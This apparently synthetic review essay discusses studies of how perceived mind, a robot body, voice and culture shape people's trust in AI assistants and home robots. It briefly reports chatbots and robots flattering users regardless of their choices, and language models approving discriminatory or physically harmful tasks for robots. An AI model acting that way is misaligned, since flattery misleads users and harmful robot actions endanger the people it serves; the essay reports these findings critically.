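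In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. Other participants read that Corion had both capacities or neither.

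Sentience raised mind ratings more than autonomy did. In the two experiments that tested the capacities separately, sentience raised the ratings by about 45 points out of 100 and autonomy by about 28. People also inferred each capacity from the other. For example, people who were told only that Corion could feel also rated it as much more autonomous.

Autonomy increased agreement that AI may harm people in all three experiments that tested this effect, while sentience did so in only one of three. The effects were small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and less in the largest experiment. The questions about harm were about AI in general and did not mention Corion.

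Pauketat and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance, so their results cannot show whether anyone would take Corion's advice. They do show that "agency" covers qualities that could affect reliance in opposite ways. A robot that remembers where the tablets are has a reassuring kind of agency, but an owner has good reason to stop depending on one that decides to read about the weather instead of helping. Robot companies use "autonomous" in a third sense, to mean that no human operator is in control, and customers may not always understand it that way.

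Perceived experience could still influence how people use a chatbot, even if it doesn't make them take its advice. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), 46 people recruited in places such as fairs and a museum chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Before the chat, half read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and the other half read that it was a program with neither.

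Both groups rated Jackie low as a companion. People who had read about its mind were somewhat more open to feeling in step with it, as if they and Jackie were doing something together, but were no more likely to think it could inspire or improve them. The published difference in feeling in step, 0.42 points out of 7, is too small to fit the accompanying significance test, and the other figures imply a difference of about 0.8.

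Participants who believed before the chat that AI could feel were also more inclined to see Jackie as someone to be in step with, while those who believed it could reason and plan were more inclined to see Jackie as a source of inspiration. These results are suggestive at best, because the sample was small and there were only weak signs that the descriptions had changed how much mind participants saw in Jackie. If the results hold, owners who think their robot can feel might spend more time with it and tell it more, while their willingness to accept its answers might depend on how intelligent they think it is.

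### Older systems and current ones

Several of these studies used systems that newer models have since overtaken, and others used no working AI at all:

| Study | What participants judged | Date | Reliance measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | ChatGPT by name, with advice from people | July–August 2024 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | Language models in general | November 2024 | No |
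| Chen and colleagues, second study | "Theta", with text by GPT-4o | August 2025 | Yes |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 | Published 2026 | No |
| Reani and colleagues | A simulated financial adviser | Published 2026 | No |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Corion, an imaginary assistant | Published 2026; the first two experiments apparently predate ChatGPT | No |
| Banks and Li | A Replika companion | Published 2026 | No |

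No model gave any advice in the experiment with country populations, so the age of the model matters less there, but the public's opinion of ChatGPT could have changed since. The few comparisons over time do not show people seeing more mind in chatbots as the technology improves. Average consciousness ratings of ChatGPT were 25.6 in July 2023 and 21.5 in August 2024. Chen and colleagues found that ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025, while emotional ratings stayed about the same. Each comparison involved different people at each date, and Chen and colleagues also changed how they selected participants, so the declines may not be real.

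Using a chatbot may lower people's opinions of it. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's replies gave language models lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than those who had not (5.83). This is unsurprising, since half of Theta's replies were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Current assistants make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so their users might be more impressed.

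Better models also make reliance less risky, but only on questions that a language model can answer from its training, such as the population of Colombia. A robot can still be wrong about whether a particular woman swallowed a particular tablet this morning, however much its language model has learned.

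## What a body and a voice add to an AI assistant

AI assistants can change people's minds without a body. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), conversations with language models persuaded people substantially more than fixed hints or conversations with human persuaders did. A humanoid home robot gives a similar model a body and a voice. It is hard to say in general whether this makes people rely on the model more, because researchers use "embodied" to mean several different things.

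*Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* shows how loosely the word "embodied" can be used. Its participants read that household smart speakers, robot vacuum cleaners and drones were embodied AI, while chatbots, Siri and Tmall Genie were disembodied, even though Tmall Genie is a brand of smart speaker.

It is clearer to separate physical presence, humanlike form, voice and the power to act on objects. Many machines have some of these without the others:

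| Machine | In the room | Humanlike form | Voice | Acts on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | No | No | No | No |
| Animated character on a screen | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| Smart speaker | Yes | No | Yes | Only through connected devices |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Humanoid home robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A robot could seem attentive because it shares the room and can turn towards whoever is speaking. Its presence could also make its advice harder to ignore, because walking away from someone is more awkward than closing a laptop. A humanlike form can raise ratings of agency and experience, as Hietanen and colleagues found with eyes, and people may assume that a robot with hands knows how to use them. Voice is a strong cue because, until recently, almost everything that could hold a spoken conversation was a person. Spoken advice is also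 harder to check than written advice, because there is nothing to reread. A robot's ability to act may suggest that it has intentions, and it lets people rely on the robot by leaving a job to it, even if they take no advice from it.

### A robot in the room and a robot on a screen

In the first of two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested the effect of a robot's physical presence. They had 135 people play the operator of an armed drone while a life-sized humanoid robot advised them. The robot was in the room for about half of them and appeared on a screen at the same size for the others.

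In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had said it could be wrong, but not that its answers would be random.

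When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 62% of the time. Initially, 72% of their identifications were right, but only 54% were right after the robot disagreed. Because the robot disagreed at random, these figures imply that participants reversed roughly 53% of their right identifications and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they relied on the robot too much and would have done much better by ignoring it.

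Their deference was still partly reasonable. The robot had introduced itself as a machine programmed to process images, the task was hard, and nobody told participants which answers were correct. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

The experiment detected no difference in influence between the robot in the room and the robot on the screen. People did rate the robot as slightly more intelligent when it was in the room (4.09 out of 5, against 3.86) and slightly more alive (3.29, against 2.98). Those who rated it as more intelligent were also more likely to give in to it, as in the ChatGPT experiment on country populations.

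Physical presence may still have a small effect on reliance that this experiment could not detect. Presence raised perceived intelligence, and higher perceived intelligence was associated with more reliance, but both links were modest. Even if the association between perceived intelligence and reliance is entirely causal, the difference in perceived intelligence would have raised reversals by only about four percentage points, which would usually go undetected in a study of 135 people. Relying on the robot may also have led participants to rate it as more intelligent, since they rated it only after the task.

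The second experiment tested three versions of the robot online with 423 people. One was the same animated humanoid, which gestured, changed its expression and commented on each choice. Another was a motionless machine that had a camera and made the same spoken comments. The third looked like that machine but did not speak during the task and gave its verdicts in a text box.

| Robot | Identifications reversed when it disagreed | Seems humanlike (1–5) | Seems alive (1–5) |
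|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% | 2.61 | 3.08 |
| Talking machine | 68.9% | 2.54 | 3.08 |
| Machine with text box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 2.78 |

A humanoid body had no detectable added effect once the machine could talk. Holbrook and colleagues concluded that humanlike interaction modestly increased trust, based on a statistical model that also included rounds in which the robot agreed. The evidence for this is weak because each robot disagreed with its participants roughly 850 times in total, and differences of three or four percentage points in samples of that size could easily be due to chance. The study shows more clearly that a motionless machine with a text box changed people's minds about two-thirds of the time.

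Physical presence appears more important in earlier research. *Robots should be seen and not heard…sometimes* (Letheren, Jetten and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 review by Li, which found that people see physically present robots more positively than virtual ones, and another study in which people felt more empathy for the physically present ones. Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to throw books in the trash when asked by a robot in the room than by one on a screen. They add that other studies have not consistently replicated the advantage of physical robots.

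The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. A robot that asks someone to throw away a book is making a request, which feels ruder to refuse in person. In the drone task, the robot gave an opinion about an image, and its presence had no obvious bearing on whether the opinion was right. If this explanation is right, a home robot's body would matter more when it asks its owner to do something than when it tells her whether she has taken a tablet, though nobody has tested this directly.

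Uncertainty probably influenced participants in the drone task more than the robot's body did. Those who changed their answer to agree with the robot had averaged 49 out of 100 for confidence in their first answer, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants also couldn't check their answers, because the symbol was no longer visible. The 118 participants in *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) could see some evidence for themselves. They moved through a simulated city with a robot that judged whether each scene was dangerous, and they trusted its judgments more when these matched visible signs such as broken windows.

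### Voice

*Talking body* compared the effects of body and voice in a single experiment. The 785 participants each watched a three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with Otto, a travel assistant. Otto was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices: a recording of a man, the same recording distorted to sound robotic, a modern AI voice or an older synthetic one. Many viewers found the distorted voice unclear or unpleasant, so the researchers based their main conclusions on the other three.

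The voice affected how people saw Otto more than the body did. A more human voice made the assistant seem more humanlike, more alive and more likeable. The body affected only how humanlike it seemed, and viewers unexpectedly rated the loudspeaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot. The gap between the older synthetic voice and the human one was about four times as large as the gap between the two bodies. Perhaps the robot's mechanical face reminded people that they were watching a machine, while they could judge the loudspeaker only by its voice.

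Neither voice nor body significantly affected trust or perceived intelligence. This fits the drone experiments and the chatbot studies, in which reliance was associated with perceived intelligence. But Otto booked the holiday successfully in every video, and trust was high throughout, typically 5 or 6 out of 7, which left little room for a better voice to raise it. The experiment also could not show what happens when a pleasant voice gives bad advice, and viewers had no decision to make.

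In *The mind in the machine*, Waytz and colleagues had 100 people use a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some drove a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the rest drove the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Partway through the second drive, another car hit them in an almost unavoidable accident.

Participants thought Iris had more of a mind than the unnamed self-driving car, and the researchers concluded that humanlike features increased trust. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as trust. Participants' answers to the trust questions, which covered topics such as safety and willingness to give up control, did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars. The difference was in what the researchers called behavioural trust, which combined how much drivers' heart rates rose after the crash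 with how startled they looked on video. Drivers with Iris were calmer, which may mean that they trusted the car, but a familiar voice could also have relaxed them in general. Their calmness in a crash doesn't show whether they would leave the driving to a machine that drives badly.

The measure of mind causes a similar problem. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. For a car, these ratings reflect competence as much as mind, which could explain the statistical link Waytz and colleagues found between perceived mind and trust. Their analysis also included the ordinary car, which could not plan a route, so part of the link comes from self-driving rather than from Iris's human features.

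Drivers in both groups heard a person explain the controls and what was about to happen. Iris's drivers heard the explanation as coming from the car, while the experimenter read nearly the same script to drivers of the unnamed car. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of giving the car a personality rather than of adding speech.

Drivers also held Iris and its makers less responsible for the crash than the unnamed car and its makers. This was fair in that the other driver had caused the crash. If people also excused a humanlike machine's own errors, they might be slow to stop relying on it, but the experiment did not test this.

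Other research gives little reason to expect large effects from a voice alone. Letheren and colleagues collected 953 responses to descriptions of household robots and found that only some participants liked a robot more when it could hold a conversation. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial in which people used an AI by text or in one of two voice modes. The mode made no significant difference to their loneliness or how much they socialised with other people.

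### The same language model in different bodies

Most robots in older experiments followed a script or had a hidden operator. Language models let researchers put the same conversational ability into different machines, so differences between groups are more likely to come from the machine's form.

In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) tested GPT-3.5 as a text chatbot, as the humanoid robot Pepper, and as Pepper hidden behind a screen so that people could only hear it. Each of the 32 participants used all three for one of four kinds of task: learning to make a drink, haggling over a second-hand item, choosing what to pack for a trip, or making up a story.

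Ratings of human-likeness, aliveness, likeability and intelligence did not differ significantly between the three forms. The sample was small and answers varied widely, so this is weak evidence that form makes no difference. Technical faults, such as misheard words and interruptions, also affected the comparison. The hidden robot had the most faults, and people were less satisfied with it than with the text version.

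The interviews suggest that a robot's physical presence could affect reliance in ways that average ratings miss. Participants learning to make a drink mostly preferred the visible robot, and some of those who haggled said it was more reliable when they could see it. Three were less willing to negotiate over expensive things by text, including one who would discuss a coffee machine that way but not a car. A body could therefore matter more when the stakes are higher, although only a few remarks support this.

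Pepper's gaze also put pressure on people. Four participants felt uncomfortable while trying to invent a story in front of the robot, and one gave less considered answers because "I needed to respond right away." With the text version, people could think first and reread what it had written. If a robot has the same effect at home, its owner might accept wrong advice because she feels hurried, whether or not she attributes a mind to the robot.

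*To Embody or Not* (Wang, Quek and colleagues, 2025) kept the model the same but changed form and voice together. Twenty students in Singapore ranked items for surviving a plane crash, first alone and then with an AI partner, either a text chatbot or an animated man who spoke his replies. Students rated the chatbot as more competent (4.26 out of 7, against 3.54). Six complained that the animated man gave in to their opinions too easily, and two said the same of the chatbot, though both had hidden instructions to hold their ground.

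The researchers suggest that flattery seems worse when it comes from a humanlike face. But the animated man always appeared in the desert scenario and the chatbot always in the snowy one, so a simpler explanation may be that the desert conversations went worse. The students' rankings before and after the conversation could have shown how much each partner swayed them, but the study measured only the students' opinions and the style of their messages.

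Other comparisons slightly favour assistants without a humanlike body. In *Botson* (2026), users found a voice assistant running GPT-4o more helpful than a small robot running the same model (4.33 against 2.83), but overall they trusted neither more than the other to give correct answers. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with an animated human, a difference much smaller than the usual variation between people.

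These results probably have more to do with awkward technology than with bodies themselves. Botson's users said that ChatGPT's own voice sounded more natural than the robot's. Participants in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) thought the robot's gestures and voice particularly affected them, but some found the robot exhausting because it replied slowly and they could not interrupt it. It also paid compliments and stayed positive whether or not people followed its suggestions. A less awkward robot with the same manner might be considerably more persuasive than the ones studied.

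No published experiment appears to have compared how often people follow wrong advice from the same current language model in text, voice and robot form. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) had a similar design, with a robot and a chatbot that both had a voice, but it studied empathy for the machine rather than reliance on it. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* describes software that adds or removes an animated figure while keeping a commercial voice assistant's replies and voice the same. The software could isolate the effect of a humanlike form on a screen, but not that of a robot in the room.

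### When the robot does the job itself

The power to act has had the least attention in these experiments, although it changes the possible harm the most. If a chatbot gives bad advice about tablets, no harm follows until the user acts on it, and she may notice that a tablet is the wrong colour as she takes it out of the packet. A robot left to fill the pill box carries out its own error, so harm follows unless somebody steps in.

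Suppose a robot picks the wrong tablet five times in 1,000. If it only gives advice and the woman with the pill box handles every tablet, she might notice three of the five errors and take two wrong tablets. If it fills the box while she watches television, she might notice only one error and take four wrong tablets. The numbers are invented, but delegation can double the harm in this way even when the robot's accuracy and her trust in it stay the same.

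Delegation also needs a different measure of overreliance. Researchers would need to count how many of the robot's wrong actions the owner fails to prevent or correct, and record whether she had any chance to do so, instead of counting how often she follows wrong advice. Among the experiments on faulty robots, the one with the imaginary cat and its feeding robot comes closest to this, because participants had to decide how often to check rather than whether to agree. In the drone experiments, the robot only gave its opinion and the participant fired the missile.

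Seeing a mind in a robot could matter more when people give it tasks than when they ask it for advice. Someone who asks a robot to clear the kitchen table may assume that it understands her purpose and knows, as any person would, that an unopened hospital letter is not rubbish. She may then not say which papers to keep. An owner who thinks of the robot as a machine following instructions would be more likely to move the letter first. None of the experiments here tested this, and the vague instruction would be sensible if the robot had good judgement about letters.

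Fluent speech may also lead people to overestimate how well a robot can move. Kim and colleagues found that participants expected Pepper's movements to be as sophisticated as its conversation. One called it "kind of creepy" that the robot talked so well while its gestures seemed random. A new owner might similarly assume that a robot that can explain a recipe can also cook it. She would see the mistake if the robot dropped a pan, but a wrong choice of tablet is harder to notice because the robot can still place it in the pill box without fumbling.

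Language models can also generate harmful actions for robots. PsyPost's *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* describes research that tested whether models would treat people differently based on their identity, and whether they would approve harmful or impossible tasks for a robot. A prejudice that produces offensive text in a chatbot can lead a robot to discriminate against people or physically endanger them. According to Lindahl (2025), one model's output called for a robot to show facial disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. The researchers concluded that language models should not be the only systems controlling robots in sensitive settings, including home assistance. Newer models may reject more of these tasks, but a separate safety system would still be useful for ordinary mistakes.

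A machine doesn't need a humanlike body to act. A robot vacuum cleaner can damage a rug, and a software-only assistant can pay the wrong bill if its user lets it. The NEO head that Koetsier saw on a pile of books could talk its owner into a mistake but could not pour anything into a plant. A humanoid home robot combines the social features that may win people's trust with hands that can do damage, though either can exist without the other. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots with language models, treats trust as governing how much authority people give a robot, and warns that language models often make overtrust worse.

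Holbrook and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce overtrust in advice: making people think about a decision before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Neither would work for a robot that acts without giving advice. The closest equivalent is a robot that stops and asks before doing anything that can't be undone. But an owner can easily say yes from the next room, so the question protects her only if she sees what she is agreeing to. A robot that holds up a hospital letter before throwing it away gives her a much better chance of stopping it than one that asks whether it may clear the table.

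## How culture changes the effect

Most of the studies described so far took place in North America or Europe. People elsewhere may see more or less of a mind in a robot with a face and a friendly voice, or be more or less willing to have one at home. Seeing a mind in the robot may also raise their trust by a different amount. Only this last difference would change how strongly mind attribution is linked to trust, an effect statisticians call moderation.

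Suppose that within each country:

- Trust = constant + *b* × mind attribution

In an invented example, people in country A rate a robot's mind at 3 out of 7 on average, people in country B rate it at 5, and *b* is 0.3 in both. If the constants are equal, average trust is 0.6 points higher in B. But a new face that raises mind ratings by half a point would raise trust by 0.15 points in either country. If *b* were zero in B, the face would raise trust only in A, however highly people in B rated the robot's mind. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from national averages alone.

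### How much mind people see

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. They discussed everyday subjects such as food, in the survey language of each country. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, which had been instructed not to claim human traits. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike.

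The countries fell into two groups. Ratings of the chatbot, from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The gap is more than half a standard deviation, but the researchers identified the groups only after seeing the data. The grouping explains only about 7% of the variation in ratings. If one person from each group rated the chatbot, the person from the lower-scoring group would give the higher rating about a third of the time.

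In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had people in four countries rate chatbot conversations. Nigerians gave higher ratings than Americans for likability, human-likeness and trust. The language of the chat cannot fully explain the gap, because both groups used English. Real enthusiasm could explain higher ratings on all three measures, but so could rating habits, since people in some countries may choose the high end of a scale more readily.

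Three-quarters of the participants in the ten countries also rated the chatbot as conscious. In the ChatGPT experiment on country populations, run the same summer, Americans' average consciousness rating was only 22 out of 100. A quick rating after a fluent chat may partly measure how attentive the chatbot seemed. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants to explain in their own words what had or hadn't seemed human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the answers and agreed only moderately with human coders.

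Questions about a robot's mind may not mean the same thing in every culture. In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) showed photo stories about the robot iCub to 153 people from South Korea and Japan and 160 from Germany and the United States. Participants rated how well mental and mechanical explanations fitted iCub's behaviour, and placed it on a scale from robot to human. The researchers also measured participants' animism, the belief that objects or natural things can have a spirit or inner life.

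Among Western participants, those with stronger animist beliefs placed iCub closer to the human end of the scale. The statistical model explained 13% of the variation in placement, but less than 4% of the variation in how much people favoured mental explanations. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animist beliefs favoured mental explanations more, and the model explained 12% of the variation in that preference but only 0.2% of the variation in placement. Spatola and colleagues conclude that Westerners tend to understand "Does this robot have a mind?" as a question about how human it is, and East Asians as a question about whether it can think and have emotions.

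If so, a German owner and a Japanese owner who both say yes mean different things. The Japanese owner's answer would be more useful for predicting reliance, because it is closer to whether the owner thinks the robot can pay attention and remember. The evidence is thin, however. The sample included only 54 people from Japan, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each group, which does not establish that the groups differ.

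### Whether people welcome humanlike machines

People can see a mind in a machine without wanting its company. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) summarises two surveys by the psychologists Folk, Wu and Heine on attitudes to chatbots as companions, with 1,659 participants in total. The first covered 675 students in Canada of East Asian or European descent. Both groups expected to enjoy a warm conversation with a friend far more than one with a chatbot, but the gap was much smaller among the East Asian students.

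The second survey compared 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the reverse. Participants also read about somebody who had bonded with either a chatbot or another person. American and Japanese participants approved less of the bond with a chatbot, by similar amounts, while Chinese participants approved of both about equally. Grouping Chinese and Japanese people as "East Asian" would therefore hide a difference that may matter as much as the one between East and West.

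Folk and colleagues attribute the differences partly to anthropomorphism. In the student survey, their general measure of anthropomorphism did not explain a statistically significant share of the gap. A single question about whether robots are conscious did, but the researchers picked it out afterwards, and it accounted for only about a tenth of the gap. The second survey provides better evidence. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, and a new scale for the anthropomorphism of technology explained part of the difference between Americans and both other groups.

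This is still a correlation, and people may credit a chatbot with more of a mind because they like the idea of talking to one. Nobody in either survey talked to a chatbot, so the results reflect how much people expect to enjoy it, which could differ from how much they actually do.

The popular belief that Japanese people love robots has weaker support. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) compared Dutch and Japanese participants in two online experiments, each with about 160 people. On a questionnaire, the Japanese participants were slightly less negative about robots, but the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance in both experiments. The difference came mainly from feelings about robots with emotions in one experiment and from feelings about interacting with robots in the other.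 Earlier researchers using the same questionnaire found the Japanese more worried than the Dutch or Americans about robots' effect on society.

Participants also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task like the one Hietanen and colleagues used with robot eyes. Dutch and Japanese participants both found it slightly easier to pair good words with humans than with robots, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Dutch participants who were more negative about robots on the questionnaire also tended to favour humans more in the sorting task, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, but there was no such link among Japanese participants. The questionnaire may therefore measure something different in Japan, perhaps what people think is proper to say about robots.

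Ikari, Sato and colleagues found a clearer difference in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, a survey of 3,781 people in Japan and the United States. Participants judged thirteen cases of somebody mistreating a robot, such as firing a pellet gun at one in the woods. The Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable than the Americans did, by 0.54 standard deviations. This means roughly 70% of them would find it less acceptable than the average American did.

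However, people can care about a robot without trusting it. Someone who would never kick a household robot may still check the pill box after the robot tells her she has taken her tablet.

### Animism and exposure

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual explanations for such differences, one of which is religious. Shinto holds that divinity lives in mountains, seas and flowers, and over 80% of Japanese people take part in some of its practices. Buddhism also places humans among other beings rather than above them. A robot with a spirit of its own would fit easily into these beliefs. Medieval Christianity ranked humans above animals and animals above stones, and Western thought has continued to sharply separate humans from everything else. A capable machine may therefore seem like an outsider, or a threat to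 the idea that humans are special.

The other explanation is that people in Japan may be used to robots through exposure to robot pets, robot carers and friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy. Yam and colleagues offer these explanations as theory and reject the simple claim that the East likes machines more than the West.

If the religious explanation is right, people in Japan should hold more animist beliefs, but the evidence depends on which questions researchers ask. Spatola and colleagues asked whether spirits live in the sea and the mountains. East Asians agreed more than Westerners, but region explained only about 1% of the variation. Ikari and colleagues took their questions from the same scale but left out those about divinity in nature, because these were too close to Shinto doctrine. They asked instead about beliefs such as whether a handmade object holds part of its maker's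 soul, and found no difference between Japan and the United States in these beliefs or in anthropomorphism. If the cultural difference is mainly in beliefs about nature, it may have little to do with how people see home robots.

The ten-country study fits the religious explanation even less well. Japan and South Korea were in the group that found the chatbot less humanlike, along with Germany and the United States. The group that found it more humanlike included Egypt and Indonesia, which are mostly Muslim, and Brazil and Mexico, which are mostly Christian. Ikari and colleagues note that scholars do not usually regard Islam or Christianity as animistic, so a Shinto or Buddhist heritage cannot be the main reason for this pattern.

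This seems to conflict with Folk and colleagues' finding that Japanese adults anthropomorphise technology more than Americans do, but the two studies measured different things. A person may agree in general that machines can have intentions and still find a particular chatbot stilted after talking with it about food for four minutes.

Exposure to technology does not explain the cultural differences well either. In Folk and colleagues' second survey, Chinese and Japanese participants both anthropomorphised technology more than Americans did, but only the Chinese participants reported more exposure to advanced technology. Anthropomorphism still explained part of the differences in expected enjoyment after the researchers accounted for exposure, although they measured exposure with a single question and may have missed some of its influence. Ikari and colleagues likewise found no difference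 between Japan and the United States in exposure to robots and to films or stories about them. They suggest that Japanese participants may not have counted characters like Doraemon, a robot cat who behaves much like a person.

Researchers have also used exposure to explain opposite findings. They have attributed Japanese participants' positive attitudes to robots having become normal to them, and negative attitudes to knowing the machines' limits. Diana and colleagues think both explanations can be true at once. This is plausible, but the theory then needs to specify which experiences have which effect. For example, someone who frees a robot vacuum cleaner from under the sofa every morning has had a lot of exposure to robots, but that exposure is unlikely to make her trust one with her medication.

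A modified version of the religious explanation fits Ikari and colleagues' results better. In Japan, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of animism and anthropomorphism showed 0.19 standard deviations more moral concern for robots, while in the United States they showed 0.06 less. The difference between the countries was statistically significant. Americans also believed more strongly that humans are the centre of the world, and the more strongly they believed this, the less concern they showed for robots (−0.22). This link was weak in Japan, and the paper reports its direction inconsistently.

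On this account, Japanese people do not see life in objects more often than Americans do, but they draw a different conclusion when they see it. Culture moderates the effect in the strict sense, because the same attribution goes with different attitudes in different countries. However, the attitude is moral concern and the data are correlational, so the finding may not apply to trust.

### Whether human-likeness raises trust everywhere

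Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study tested how humanlike design affects trust in several cultures. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers again used GPT-4o and varied two sets of features at random:

- **Design characteristics.** The more humanlike version had a human emoji and a local first name, used informal language and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, uniform style.
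- **Conversational sociability.** The more humanlike version was warm and empathetic, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

Each participant met a chatbot with one of the four combinations. They then rated it and played a trust game for real money, in which they chose how many of their 100 points to send to the chatbot. These were the average differences between the chatbot with both humanlike sets of features and the one with neither:

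| Outcome | Effect of the most humanlike version |
|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness (1–5) | +0.39 |
| Perceived intelligence, competence and consciousness | No significant effect |
| How much users wrote | +0.25 standard deviations |
| Points sent in the trust game | +0.002 standard deviations (not significant) |

The paper gives 0.25 as the figure for the number of messages in one place and for their length in another. Either way, people engaged more with the humanlike chatbot.

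The null result in the trust game is more informative than most because the sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction. But the researchers had told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points. This gave participants a good reason to keep their points however friendly the chatbot had been, so the game may understate the effect of a warm manner on people who have no such warning. Sending points is also different from following advice. Perceived intelligence is associated with advice-taking in the chatbot experiments, and these features did not change it here, so there is little reason to think they would have made participants follow the chatbot's advice more.

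Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the average hides cultural differences. In Brazil, the humanlike features raised users' stated trust, their wish to use the chatbot again and their sense that it could be a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the social manner. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a humanlike machine is inauthentic because they know such machines well, and they compare this reaction to the uncanny valley.

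These country results are much weaker evidence than the averages. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations reliably but not a smaller one. A difference between two countries' effects would have to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the study to detect it as reliably, because each estimate has its own margin of error. The paper estimates each country's effect separately, and a significant result in Brazil and a nonsignificant one in Germany do not show that Brazilians and Germans differ.

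Some of the significant results could also be false positives. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If human-likeness had no effect, about five of them would still be significant at the 5% level. The Brazilian results all point in the same direction, which makes coincidence less likely, but they all come from the same participants, so one unusually enthusiastic group could have raised several outcomes at once.

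Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say their country comparisons are exploratory and do not support firm conclusions about particular countries. They wrote an analysis plan in advance but never registered it because of an upload error. They excluded 1,212 people, mostly for failing an attention check, which left a final sample of 2,400.

The most humanlike version raised perceived human-likeness significantly only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. It had no significant effect in Japan, India or Egypt, although the paper's summary states that humanlike design increased anthropomorphism in every country. The fall in trust among Japanese participants is therefore weak evidence about how they respond when they see more of a mind in a machine. They may simply have been annoyed by the emojis or uneven reply times.

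Anthis and colleagues tested more directly whether countries differ, with 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides of 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by calling the user "my darling" or mentioning a sister. Each participant rated ten conversations without knowing that they were artificial.

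Companionlike behaviour slightly lowered ratings of human-likeness (by 0.06 points), likability (0.04), cognitive trust (0.04) and affective trust (0.03). Indians and Nigerians reported more trust in chatbots than Americans did, but participants' reactions to the behaviour did not differ significantly among the four countries. The study could detect average changes of a few hundredths of a point, so it would probably have detected a clear rise in trust in any one country.

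This result is evidence against large cultural differences, at least for this kind of behaviour. But participants read someone else's conversation, in English. A stranger's chatbot that says "my darling" may seem ridiculous to people who would enjoy hearing it themselves, in their own language. One study stresses cultural variation and the other found none, but Diaz worked on both, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

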